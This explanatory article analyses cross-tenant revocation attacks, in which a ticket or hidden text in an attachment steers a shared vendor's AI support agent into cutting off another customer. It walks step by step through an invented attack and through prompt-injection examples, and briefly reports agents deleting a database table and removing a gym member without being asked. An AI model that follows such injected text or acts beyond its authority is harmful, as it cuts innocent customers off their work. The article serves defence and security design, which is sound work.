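# Cross-tenant revocation attacks on AI support agents: when a competitor's ticket cuts off another customer

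## Support agents and the accounts they can change

A cross-tenant revocation attack uses input from one customer of a shared online service to make the service's AI support agent cut off a different customer. A tenant is one customer organisation on such a service, for example a clinic that uses the same scheduling program as thousands of others. The support agent is an AI system that reads customers' requests and can call tools that change their accounts. Revocation means any action that removes access, from ending a login session to suspending a customer's whole workspace. The attack is possible because an agent that answers every customer's tickets may also be able to act on every customer's account.

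### How shared software keeps customers apart

A multi-tenant service runs one copy of its software for all its customers. The vendor can give each customer a separate database, or separate tables within one database, but many vendors put all customers' records in the same tables. For most teams, this is the simplest way to grow as long as the separation between customers' records is firmly enforced, according to *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026), a guide from the database company Cockroach Labs.

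Shared systems usually separate tenants with a tenant identifier, a column on each record that names its owner. When a request comes in, the software works out from the login which tenant it belongs to and limits the database query to rows with that tenant's identifier. A clinic that asks for its appointments gets only its own, even though other clinics' appointments are in the same table. Every part of the program has to add this condition every time, but a developer may forget it when writing a new kind of query, or an agent that composes its own queries may leave it out. Cockroach Labs therefore recommends row-level security, in which the database itself applies the condition to every read and write. The company sells a database with this feature, but the reasoning holds for any database that offers it.

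Row-level security still relies on the application to tell the database which tenant it is working for, and in Cockroach's product anyone with the administrator role bypasses the rule. Cockroach Labs also warns that a service account with access to all tenants' data undermines the isolation. Support departments tend to want such an account because the next ticket may come from any customer. The support console can therefore usually open any customer's records, and an AI agent that takes over the console's work gets the same access unless the vendor narrows it.

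### One ticket, from arrival to log entry

Suppose a clinic's office manager writes to the scheduling vendor that a receptionist left on Friday and asks the vendor to switch off the receptionist's login.

The ticketing software stores the message, the sender's address and any attachments. In *The agent that talks can't look. The agent that looks can't talk* (2026), Fred Zhao of the support software company Pylon lists material that can come with a message: a forwarded email thread, an attached PDF and the text inside a screenshot, all written by people outside the vendor. The software then assembles the model's context, which is the text the model works from: the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the ticket.

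The system then has to match "our receptionist" to a particular record. At Pylon, the surrounding software fills in the account and the contact's email from its own system fields, which Zhao writes the agent can't see or change. Other products leave more to the model. Zendesk, one of the most widely used ticketing systems, has a feature called auto assist that suggests actions to human support staff. Auto assist uses generative AI to extract the inputs for those actions from the conversation, so an order number that a customer mentions in passing becomes the one the action runs on.

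The model now writes a tool call. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes, developers show the model a list of tool definitions, the model emits a structured request, a host program executes it, and the result goes back into the model's context. For the clinic, the request might read `disable_user(tenant="clinic-0412", user="reception2")`. The model writes this text without logging in to any system.

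That software needs its own login, the service credential. Whose identity it carries depends on the product. On Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce, an agent for a company's own employees acts as the employee who typed the request, whereas a customer-facing agent acts under its own identity. In *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, Salesforce asks developers to take extra care in the second case, because the customer's own permissions no longer limit what the action can do. Zendesk similarly warns that the connection behind custom actions that call its own systems may have greater access than either support staff or customers.

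The vendor's account system receives a valid login and a well-formed command, and it disables the receptionist's account. It usually logs the change under the name of the service credential. For example, when a Zendesk workflow acts on an outside system, Zendesk attributes the action to whoever connected that system, and it advises companies to make the connection with a dedicated service account. To find out which customer asked for the change, an investigator has to match the log entry against the ticket.

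### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who someone is, while authorization determines whether that person may do a particular thing. Surapani and colleagues separate the two because they fail differently. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a request. In the clinic's case, the service credential authenticates the agent to the account system, but it does not establish whether the message came from the office manager, or whether an office manager at that clinic may remove users.

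Salesforce offers a ready-made way for support agents to verify customers with an emailed code. *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) describes the steps. The agent asks for a username or email address, the system emails a code, and the customer types it back. If the code is correct, the system sets one variable that marks the customer as verified and another that holds the customer's ID. Filters block sensitive actions until the first variable is set. Those actions then take the customer's ID from the second variable, so in Ozil's example of a fictitious resort, the agent can make bookings only for the verified guest.

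Salesforce sets the same pattern as a minimum for add-on developers whose customer-facing actions touch private data, and illustrates it with an order lookup. The action takes the verified ID from a variable the customer cannot write to, fetches that customer's orders, and searches only those for the order number the customer typed. This simple form of authorization prevents customers from finding a stranger's order by typing its number.

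The emailed code shows that the requester controls a mailbox, but Salesforce itself distinguishes this from full authentication, which it leaves each company to add. The code also reveals little about the requester's rank, so a trainee at the clinic with a mailbox on file could pass the check as easily as the manager. Intercom, whose support agent is called Fin, recommends signed login tokens for its chat window. Those tokens do not cover email and other channels, where Intercom advises one-time codes or something equally secure.

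Intercom also tells companies to have their own server check that the user has a right to the data, whatever identifier it receives. This check is meant to address two risks. A bad actor may give Fin an identifier that belongs to someone else's account, or Fin may hallucinate one, a risk Intercom calls low but not zero.

### Instructions in the text

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the instructions of whoever wrote the text. Zhao explains that it works because a stranger's text arrives through the same channel as the operator's instructions, and the model has no reliable way to tell them apart. He connects it to an older idea in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that a stranger tricks into using its authority on the stranger's behalf.

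In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. For example, a customer opens an internet provider's support chat and tells the agent to stop discussing broadband and write a limerick about a heron, and the agent does. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the model reads in the course of its work. For example, a supplier adds a line at the foot of a PDF invoice asking any AI assistant to end its reply with the word "marmalade". The supplier's customer attaches the invoice to a billing ticket without noticing the line, and the agent ends its reply with "marmalade".

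The customer with the invoice is who she claims to be, so she would pass the emailed-code check, and the agent would still follow the supplier's instructions. Authentication therefore does very little against indirect injection, since it identifies who sent the ticket but not who wrote the text inside it.

### The kinds of revocation

Support tools can remove access in many ways, and the ways differ mostly in how many people they hit and how easily someone can reverse them. Several of the examples below come from connectors to Okta, a service that many companies use to manage logins. From mildest to most severe:

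1. Ending sessions. This logs the user out everywhere. In ServiceNow's *Okta Spoke*, clearing a user's sessions simply forces a new login, so the user can undo it at once.
2. Cancelling a subscription's renewal. Cancelling a ChatGPT plan stops future renewals, as OpenAI's *Canceling your ChatGPT subscription* sets out, and TimelinesAI, a small software vendor, keeps the service running until the billing cycle ends. A customer who notices in time can normally resubscribe without a gap.
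3. Removing a user from a group. The user loses whatever the group opened. Zendesk offers steps for both removing and adding members, so staff can reverse it at once if they know which group it was.
4. Suspending a user. The login stops working but the account stays intact. The automation company BlinkOps lists an "Unsuspend User" action next to *Suspend User*, and the reversal is a single step.
5. Cancelling an API key, the secret with which a customer's own programs log in. Those programs stop working, possibly all together. Vendors do not usually revive a cancelled key, so the customer has to create a new one and install it wherever the old one was in use. That can take minutes or days.
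6. Deactivating a user. Okta's *Deactivate User* describes this as an operation that "can't be recovered". ServiceNow notes that it strips the user's groups and application assignments, and Workato's *Okta* page warns that it may destroy data such as email or files.
7. Suspending a workspace. Every user at the tenant loses access together, along with any customers who depend on them. If the vendor keeps the data, it can lift the suspension in one step, but the tenant itself generally cannot.
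8. Deleting an account or workspace. OpenAI tells its users that deletion is permanent. Nobody can undo it, short of a vendor restoring a backup.

Deactivation can be harder to undo than it looks, even though Zendesk also provides an "Activate user" step for Okta. Activation gives the person a working login again, but there is no reason to expect it to restore files that an application deleted in the meantime, and someone may have to rebuild the groups and assignments by hand.

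### What deployed agents may do

Some vendors have put an agent inside the customer's dashboard. Cloudflare, which runs websites' network infrastructure, lets customers ask in plain language for changes to their domain records and security rules. Its agent, *Agent Lee*, makes a change only after the customer explicitly approves it, and each session covers only the account the customer has logged in to. The agent cannot reach passwords or API tokens, and human support staff still handle account recovery.

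The web host Hostinger goes further, letting its agent delete domain records, restart a customer's server and buy services. The agent shows a confirmation card before doing anything irreversible or significant. Hostinger does not let it reinstall a server from scratch, according to TechRadar's *Meet VPS Kodee*, which used the agent's earlier name. In cPanel, a control panel that many hosts supply, the hosting company decides whether the AI assistant may change anything, and the changes are low-risk ones such as creating an email account, according to cPanel's guide *Using the AI assistant*.

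Confirmation cards protect customers from the agent's mistakes, but they do less against a dishonest requester, who will confirm the action. This matters little in a dashboard, because the login has already determined which account the action affects.

The support platforms that other companies buy and configure are more open-ended. Fin can change an order's status or a user's details through Intercom's data connectors, which can also send delete commands to a company's systems. Intercom warns that testing a delete call on a user "will actually delete them". In examples published by Fin's makers, the agent changes subscription plans on its own and refunds damaged items without human help below a threshold such as $100, while larger refunds go to staff. Fin's *Procedures* (2026) announced an optional feature from May 2026 that lets a company pause the agent at any step it chooses until a colleague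 approves.

According to Zhao, Pylon's customer-facing agent replies without review but has no outside connectors unless a company turns them on, while a person must approve each reply from the agents that can look through ticket history.

Zendesk advises companies to let auto assist run read-only actions without approval, but to require staff approval for refunds and other changes. The approval step is useful because, as Zendesk acknowledges, an action approved in advance may run earlier than the written procedure intends, or without its preconditions being met. This hardly matters for a shipping lookup, but it could let a revocation go through without the identity check it requires.

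These products can now revoke access through identity connectors. In March, Zendesk (2026) announced connectors to Okta and Microsoft Entra ID that let companies automatically remove access when employees leave. The Okta step that deactivates a user requires only a user ID. Zendesk intends the connectors for employee and IT service, where the people losing access work for the company that runs the agent. But the steps are part of action flows, which Zendesk also lets customer-facing AI agents run. A company that keeps its customers' logins in Okta could therefore, it seems, let a customer-facing agent deactivate them. The product documentation does not show how many companies have set this up.

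Staff still handle most of the hardest cases. TimelinesAI lets workspace owners cancel a subscription themselves but sends them to its support team to delete a workspace. At OpenAI, an automated system summarises whether a customer qualifies for a refund, and *How do I request a refund for my ChatGPT subscription* then directs the customer to the support team. Anthropic lets eligible signed-in customers cancel and refund a plan inside its support messenger, though *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* does not specify whether an AI agent makes the change. Customers who cannot sign in to OpenAI or Anthropic have to write to the support team, and so would anyone whose access an agent had wrongly removed.

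## What a cross-tenant revocation attack is

Most safeguards on today's support agents concern the requester's own account. A cross-tenant revocation attack reaches somebody else's. A revocation counts as one when four conditions hold together:

1. The input comes from outside the victim tenant.
2. The support agent can revoke the victim's access.
3. Nobody with authority over the victim ordered the revocation.
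4. The input causes the revocation.

Suppose that two rival caterers, Alder and Birch, both send their quotes and invoices through the same vendor's software. Alder writes to the vendor's support agent, and the agent disables the login of Birch's administrator. This invented incident meets all four conditions. If any one were missing, it would be a different kind of incident, usually with a different remedy.

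### Taking away one condition at a time

Suppose the ticket comes from a cook at Birch who has fallen out with the administrator. Birch suffers just as much, but the ticket would work even if the vendor separated its customers perfectly, because the cook and the administrator belong to the same tenant. The ticket works because the vendor doesn't check the cook's rank. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, demonstrated a similar attack within one organisation. A developer asked the coding tool Cursor to carry out a ticket, and the agent deleted a table of insurance claims because instructions it had loaded for the job called for it.

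"Outside" refers to whoever wrote the text, so the condition still holds if Alder hides its instruction in a PDF quote that an unsuspecting Birch employee attaches to one of Birch's own tickets. This form is harder to stop because the agent is supposed to be working on Birch's account.

If the agent has no tool that removes access, or its login reaches only Alder's account, Alder's ticket may still mislead the model. The model may even reply that it has removed Birch's administrator, but she keeps her access. An agent that can only read can still do other damage, such as leaking data. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, researchers at the security firm Zenity built a replica of a McKinsey customer-service agent, connected it to a Salesforce test environment and got it to disclose customer records. If the agent can only recommend a removal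 to a member of staff who then carries it out, Alder has deceived a person, which is closer to ordinary help-desk fraud, unless the staff approve whatever the agent proposes.

To illustrate the condition about authority, suppose Alder has bought Birch, and Birch has registered Alder's IT manager as an administrator of both companies. The same ticket from her is then routine work. Arrangements like this are common enough that Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, treat a login covering several tenants as normal in delegated administration. The vendor also has authority over Birch, within its contract. If Alder reports Birch for sending fraudulent invoices, and the vendor's abuse team investigates and suspends Birch, Alder's report caused the suspension, but someone entitled to order it made the decision. If the agent suspends Birch on the report alone, nobody entitled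 to make that decision has made it, and a false report is as effective as a prompt injection.

Finally, suppose the agent refuses Alder's request, and an hour later, while handling an unrelated ticket, picks the wrong user ID and disables Birch's administrator by accident. Alder's attack failed, and the accidental revocation is a malfunction for the vendor to fix. Causing a revocation has to mean steering the agent towards the victim, because every ticket prompts the agent to do something.

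Real cases will be harder to judge. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) define an instruction as an input that caused an action. They concede that applying this definition requires working out which inputs caused the model's action, which remains an open research problem, and that influence comes in degrees. In practice, an investigator could replay Alder's ticket many times with and without the suspicious passage and compare how often the agent calls the tool. This would only give frequencies, so the investigator would still have to judge whether the passage caused the call in the actual incident.

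The four conditions don't require intent, so an Alder employee who types Birch's workspace name by mistake can meet them all. "Attack" is then an unfair word for what she did, but Birch loses the same login because the same check is missing.

### Alder's ticket, step by step

The vendor has given its support agent a tool called `revoke_access(tenant_id, user_id, reason)` and a service credential valid for every tenant. Birch has one administrator. During the week both caterers are bidding for a large contract, an employee at Alder opens a ticket.

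1. The ticket arrives. The employee has logged in as herself, and the ticketing software correctly records Alder as the sender, so a login check passes. The software could now fix the session's scope, meaning the set of tenants it may act on, to Alder alone. This vendor uses one scope for all tickets.
2. The software puts the ticket into the model's context. The ticket describes a billing problem and presents the removal of a Birch user as a step towards solving it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this a task-aligned framing, as opposed to a crude demand that has nothing to do with the task. A filter could look for suspicious instructions and hold the ticket, but this one resembles an ordinary request.
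3. The agent searches the vendor's customer directory and gets back Birch's tenant ID and its administrator's user ID. A search limited to the sender's own tenant would have returned nothing. Alder could still supply the identifiers itself if it had come across them, so this check is an obstacle more than a barrier.
4. The model writes the tool call, with Birch's tenant ID, the administrator's user ID and a reason such as "duplicate account". The model could decline here. A tool with no `tenant_id` argument would give it no way to name Birch, which is the remedy Baig and colleagues propose for what they call a stochastic deputy, a deputy whose choices can differ from one run to the next.
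5. The host program receives the call. It confirms that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right type. Per-call authorization, a check by ordinary software on whether this requester may do this to this target, would have stopped the call, since an Alder employee has no right to remove anyone at Birch.
6. The account system receives a valid command from a valid service credential and accepts it. If the host program had sent a credential limited to Alder, the account system would have refused.
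7. Before disabling the login, the vendor could ask Birch's administrator through her registered phone number or email address, or wait a day. It does neither, and her login stops working.

Someone who reads the log a week later will find a plausible reason for the change, which the model composed from Alder's ticket.

The gap at the fifth step is common in the software developers use to build agents. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with the values it contains, is allowed. They leave developers to add that check themselves. In his demonstration, a scripted stand-in for a compromised model tried to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change on a mock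 payment system, while his own checking program, ScopeGate, refused it. He tested payouts, but Alder's call is similar because every argument is well formed and one of them belongs to the wrong party.

Limits on scope and checks on each call don't depend on software interpreting the ticket correctly, as filters and refusals do. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested the difference with a chain in which one agent approved actions and another carried them out on a database of email records. They replaced the approving agent with a compromised routine that forged its approvals. With no further checks, every unsafe action went through. When the system also required a signed token and consulted a separate list of permitted actions, none did, even though the approving agent was still compromised.

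In a smaller run, the researchers also gave the attacker the signing key. The signature alone then stopped no attacks, while the list of permitted actions still stopped all of them. Alder's genuine login has the same limitation as that signature. The result depends on someone writing the list correctly, and Safin and colleagues wrote their own. The experiment altered email records and did not touch anyone's login.

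Several of the checks stop working if Alder's instruction arrives inside Birch's own ticket. Limiting the scope to the sender's tenant limits it to Birch, and the directory search correctly returns Birch's users. Per-call authorization stops the call only if the Birch employee who sent the ticket has no right to remove an administrator. If she does, the vendor has to rely on the filter, the model's refusal, or checking with someone at Birch before revoking the login.

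### The confused deputy

The idea that explains Alder's success is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers could name a file where the compiler would write debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in another file in SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to anything in that directory.

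The company also kept its billing records in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy looked for a faulty line of code and didn't find one. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. A list of forbidden file names would have needed an update whenever a sensitive file was added to the directory. Hardy thought the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

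The support agent is in the compiler's position. It has both the service credential and whatever authority Alder's employee brings to the conversation, and a call to `revoke_access` doesn't indicate which one it is using. As with the compiler, the customer only has to supply a name, because the agent already has the power to act on it. A tool that was safe while the agent's login reached one customer can become dangerous when the vendor widens the login, even if nobody changes the tool.

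Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer who could not write to the billing file would have had no such token to hand over, and knowing the file's name would not have helped. In Alder's case, the equivalent would be a tool that accepts only account tokens the software has issued to the requester.

Siu and colleagues give a formal version for AI agents. They describe a system's permissions as a set of pairs, R, in which a pair means that one party may access or influence another. An agent is a confused deputy when it acts on a target and:

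- `(user, target) ∉ R`, so the user who asked has no right to the target
- `(agent, target) ∈ R`, so the agent does have one

Their example is an employee who asks an assistant for everyone's salaries and gets them, because the assistant can open the personnel database and the employee can't. In Alder's case, the user is an Alder employee with no authority over the login of Birch's administrator. The agent has that authority and disables the login.

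The definition is sound, but anyone implementing the wider framework in software should be careful. Siu and colleagues class the confused deputy as a failure of "source authorization", yet their general test for that property checks only whether the source of an instruction is authenticated. Alder's employee is authenticated, so a vendor that implemented only that test would let her ticket through. The check also has to cover whether the requester may act on the target.

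Siu and colleagues also set aside attacks on availability, such as floods of traffic, on the grounds that standard measures largely deal with them. Birch does lose availability, but through a single valid command, which flood defences would not stop. That command makes an unauthorised change to Birch's account record, which is a violation of integrity and so falls within their framework.

The formal definition does not cover every cross-tenant revocation attack. When Alder's PDF arrives in a ticket from a Birch employee who is allowed to remove users, the requester does have a right to the target. Siu and colleagues would call this indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action did not serve the task. If nothing checks whether the requester has a right to the target, Alder could succeed without an injection, by sending a polite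 request that contains Birch's identifiers.

Splitting the work between two agents does not remove the problem by itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a confused deputy problem in which an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. If a vendor let one agent read tickets and another change accounts, the first could pass Alder's request to the second.

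This weakness exists in working products. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, reports a month of attacks on two internal assistants that a company's employees used in Slack. The assistants acted through service accounts with excessive permissions when they should have used the permissions of whoever was asking. The abstract lists no case in which either assistant removed somebody's access.

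### Incidents that look alike

In an account takeover, the attacker gains control of the victim's account. In a cross-tenant revocation attack, Alder neither gets nor wants access to Birch's account, and benefits from Birch being unable to work. The two can overlap, since an account thief may lock the owner out, and Alder may pose as Birch's administrator when it asks for access to be removed. That request is still a cross-tenant revocation attack, because it comes from outside Birch and the real administrator didn't order it. The difference matters to a vendor that puts its strictest checks on password resets and email address changes, where someone might get in. The vendor may guard removals less carefully, because taking access away looks like the cautious choice.

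A cross-tenant data leak gives the victim's information to someone else. In Siu and colleagues' example, a customer-service agent looks up one user's balance and then mentions it to another user. Baig and colleagues tested cross-tenant reads of this kind but not revocations. A revocation need not disclose anything. Alder may see only a message that the agent has finished, so a system that scans replies for other customers' data would find nothing.

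Alder could also lock Birch's administrator out without any agent. Many login systems are designed to block an account after several wrong passwords, so Alder could keep entering wrong ones for her username. Such a block often expires after a set time, and a vendor can reduce the problem by slowing down repeated guesses. But a login that an agent has disabled stays disabled until somebody restores it.

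An agent can also remove someone's access with no hostile text involved. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* retells a case from the Australian broadcaster ABC. A man named Andrew, who was using Anthropic's Claude through the agent software OpenClaw, asked whether it could move him up the waitlist for a class. It took another member off the list, and when he asked it to put that person back, it replied that it couldn't. Andrew had not asked it to remove anyone. The agent was his own, and a flaw in the gym's booking software let it remove the other member. The equivalent at Alder's vendor would be the agent disabling a Birch user when asked to remove a departing Alder employee of the same name. Per-call authorization would stop that too.

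Writers on agent security often use "revocation" in a different sense, to mean withdrawing an agent's own permissions, where the concern is access that lasts too long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that withdrawing permissions mid-task should interrupt the agents at work, since a check at the start would miss the change. Beede found that one assistant still had access to GitHub after someone had explicitly disconnected it. Withdrawing the support agent's credential would be a sensible response to Alder's ticket, provided it took effect immediately.

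### What is on the public record

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a cross-tenant revocation attack on a real support agent. Researchers and security companies have published similar cases, but each lacks at least one part of the attack.

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes tests in which real customer-service agents disclosed one customer's data to another person or acted on a customer's behalf without her consent. The work earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties. None of the published cases is a revocation. The Jerusalem Post reported a demonstration by Zenity in which fake service requests led Salesforce's Einstein agent to redirect all customer communications to addresses the attackers controlled. This changed other people's records through the ticket queue, but everyone could still log in.

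Other cases reduce availability without targeting a particular customer. Trend Micro, which sells security products, outlines a scenario in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* in which a prompt hidden in a support ticket leads an agent to encrypt every customer email in a database.

The closest match is a fictional incident-response exercise for companies, Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026). An invented booking company with 35 staff runs a support agent called Harbor, whose credential can read and write any tenant's data. One morning Harbor begins editing the records of 19 customers not mentioned in the ticket, but it doesn't cut anyone off. The players have to act before they learn whether a customer's ticket, an outsider with the credential or a fault in Harbor caused the edits.

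A real vendor would face the same uncertainty, so the lack of reports is weaker evidence than it might seem. Birch would see that a login had stopped working, and the vendor would see its own agent's name in the log beside a reasonable-looking explanation. Both might blame a support error. The lack of reports could also mean that very few vendors let a customer-facing agent disable users, so there has been little to attack.

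## The harm of being cut off

However Birch and the vendor interpret the log entry, Birch has to run its catering business with limited or no access to the program that holds its quotes and invoices. If the agent has disabled only the administrator's login, the other staff can keep working, but nobody may be able to add a user or update the payment card. If the agent has suspended the whole workspace, the staff can't even look up tomorrow's delivery addresses.

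The damage spreads to whatever Birch has connected to the workspace. Its website may send enquiries into the program, and its accounting software may collect new invoices every night. If the agent cancels the API key behind these connections, both fail, possibly without anyone at Birch noticing. A couple planning a wedding might fill in Birch's form, hear nothing and book someone else. Birch's data still exists at this point, but a vendor that treats the account as closed may permanently delete it after a grace period if nobody contests the wrongful closure in time.

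### What an outage might cost

The cost depends on how long the outage lasts, when it happens and how much repair work remains afterwards. An estimate for Birch shows how these compare. All the figures are invented:

- Birch sends ten quotes in an eight-hour working day. Clients accept one in five, and each accepted quote earns $300 in profit, which makes $600 a day.
- During an outage, half of that profit goes to competitors ($300 a day), and two employees on $25 an hour lose half their time ($200 a day). The running cost is therefore $500 a day.
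- The large contract would earn $40,000 in profit. Birch has a 40% chance of winning it with a proper bid and a 10% chance if it has to improvise one, so an outage at the deadline costs it $12,000 on average.
- Reconnecting the website and the accounting software takes one employee a day ($200). If the vendor has deleted the data, retyping 400 client records takes another 100 hours ($2,500).

| Outage | Lost orders and staff time | Contract | Repair | Total |
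|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours on a quiet day | $125 | $0 | $200 | $325 |
| Two hours across the bid deadline | $125 | $12,000 | $200 | $12,325 |
| Ten working days, no deadline | $5,000 | $0 | $200 | $5,200 |
| Ten working days, then deletion | $5,000 | $0 | $2,700 | $7,700 |

On these assumptions, a two-hour outage at the deadline costs more than twice as much as a two-week outage at an ordinary time. It would still cost more even if it cut Birch's chance of winning by only 13 percentage points. Because Alder can choose the day, while accidents happen at random, records of accidental outages probably understate the cost of a deliberate one of the same length.

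### Customers cut off by mistake

The best-documented wrongful loss of access is an accident at Atlassian, whose programs Jira and Confluence many companies use to track work and store documents. On 5 April 2022, an Atlassian script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. In its review, Atlassian (2022) explained that engineers had meant to remove an old add-on app from those sites, but the team that requested the deletion passed on the sites' identifiers instead of the app's. The deletion interface accepted either kind and assumed the input was correct.

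Colleagues who had reviewed the script checked how it called the interface but not the identifiers. A first run on 30 sites had gone well because its identifiers were correct. Like Alder's tool call, each command in the resulting deletions was valid but named the wrong target.

Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard workflow. A customer filed the first support ticket eight minutes after the script started. Most of the other affected customers could not use the normal support form, which required a login and a valid site address. The script had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators, so Atlassian had to search billing systems and old tickets to find out whom to call. Customers who used Statuspage, Atlassian's tool for telling their own customers about outages, lost that too.

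The first customers got their sites back on 8 April and the last on 18 April. Atlassian had backups, and no customer permanently lost more than five minutes of data. Recovery was slow because each site had to be put back together. The first method created a new site with new identifiers, so engineers had to replace the old identifiers in every system that held them. This method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. A second method reused the old identifiers and took about 12 hours per site.

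The two weeks are a poor guide to what Birch would face, because Atlassian already knew how to restore one site and was unprepared only for hundreds. But a fault that affects hundreds of customers at once is easy to notice, while a single caterer's disabled login looks like a routine support problem and may wait in the queue with the others. Atlassian (2022) later reduced the number of services that could delete sites and announced a delay before site deletions.

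Railway hosts other companies' programs and uses Google Cloud as one of its suppliers. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's production account, along with many others (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*). This was not an attack either. Railway's engineers identified the cause within nine minutes of the first alarm and contacted their account manager at Google, a contact that a small caterer would not have. Google restored access ten minutes later, but the outage lasted about eight hours.

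Restoring the account did not restart its disks, servers and networking, which each needed separate recovery. Customers' programs on Railway's own machines and on Amazon's cloud stayed up, but the system that directed visitors to them was on Google's cloud. When the stored copies of its directions expired, every program Railway hosted became unreachable. Then GitHub, which many of Railway's users log in through, began limiting the flood of retried requests, and this blocked some logins and builds. As InfoQ (2026) observed, spreading a service across several of one provider's data centres does not protect it when the provider suspends the account.

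Some mistaken cutoffs end sooner. Twilio's *Account Suspension Error* (2026) is a status notice about a small subset of accounts that the company, which handles calls and text messages for other businesses, suspended in error and later reactivated. A cutoff is easiest to reverse when the vendor has only switched something off and nothing else has expired or restarted in the meantime.

### Rivals who already do this

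Businesses already get platforms to cut off their competitors by filing false reports or by paying the people who process reports. None of the cases below involved an AI agent.

In November 2023, Google sued two men, apparently based in Vietnam, over false copyright notices. US copyright law protects a service such as Google Search from liability for other people's infringements if, among other conditions, it quickly removes material after receiving a proper notice. According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), the men used at least 65 accounts to file notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, particularly those of competing shops that sold printed T-shirts. They claimed to represent Amazon or Elon Musk, and in one company name field they typed "TESTTT".

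Google checked that notices contained the required elements, and removed a significant number of the pages before anyone realized what was happening. One retailer lost more than $5 million in revenue after the men targeted over 35,000 of its addresses between August and December 2022, including the holiday season. Google put its own loss on that customer at $2 million to $3 million. The defendants never appeared in court, so nobody challenged these figures. The retailer kept its website throughout and lost only the visitors that Google's search results would have sent, which is less severe than losing an account.

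A closer counterpart to Alder's ticket comes from Amazon's marketplace. In *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2020), prosecutors alleged that consultants to sellers had paid over $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. Some of them allegedly used their access to Amazon's network to suspend competitors' accounts. One of the accused had taken bribes as a seller-support associate before he became a consultant and recruited his former colleagues. CBS News reported that the suspensions were allegedly temporary.

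Amazon's support staff, like the support agent at Alder's vendor, could act on accounts that had nothing to do with the person asking. The consultants had to find and bribe an employee, whereas Alder only has to write a ticket. Sometimes a form was enough at Amazon too. The consultant Hadis Nuhanovic and his associates got a competitor suspended by filing a false intellectual-property complaint, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison for bribery*.

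Some people sell social media account bans as a service. Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, found sellers who offered to get Instagram accounts banned, and free scripts that report an account repeatedly. One script stops after about 40 reports to stay under Instagram's limit. A ban cost $60 or less, the security company Tripwire noted, and a common method was to copy the target's account and then falsely report the target for impersonation. A man known as OBN claimed to have made about $300,000 from getting accounts banned and restored, according to ProPublica. Meta has sued another man, alleging that Instagram disabled accounts on the same day he filed false reports about them, according to Court Watch. Mass reporting probably affects thousands of Europeans, although AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* found it less common than insults and other harassment.

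These cases show that some businesses will pay to have a rival removed. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen on business software, where a company may not know which program its rival uses.

### Why vendors guard removal less

The false reports worked partly because the platforms treated removal as the cautious choice. Security staff have good reasons to think the same way. A well-designed system refuses access unless a rule allows it, and an administrator who suspects that a thief has an employee's password should disable the account before investigating. Wrongly locking someone out is easier to discover than letting a thief in, because the person locked out will complain. It is also easier to fix, because the vendor can restore access but can't recall leaked data.

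Both arguments assume that the attacker wants access, and they weaken when the attacker wants someone else to lose it. Atlassian's customers wanted to complain, but most of them could not use the support form without the sites they had lost. Access can also come back too late to matter, as it would for Birch after the bid deadline or for a shop after the holiday season. If a vendor cuts off access whenever it is in doubt, Alder can get Birch cut off just by creating doubt.

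Refusing by default is still sound if the vendor applies it to the right request. Alder is asking the vendor to change another company's account, so refusing means leaving Birch's account alone. The vendor would be wrong to treat having no access as the neutral state, because Birch already has access and is paying for it.

Slowing down every removal would help a thief who is using a stolen login. That is a reason to let Birch's administrator cut off Birch's own users within minutes, but the vendor can do so without accepting the same order from Alder. If an outsider reports a stolen Birch login, the vendor can start by ending the user's sessions, the mildest kind of revocation.

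### Who may have to pay

Birch could pursue Alder, the vendor or both, but no existing remedy was designed for a ticket that steers an agent.

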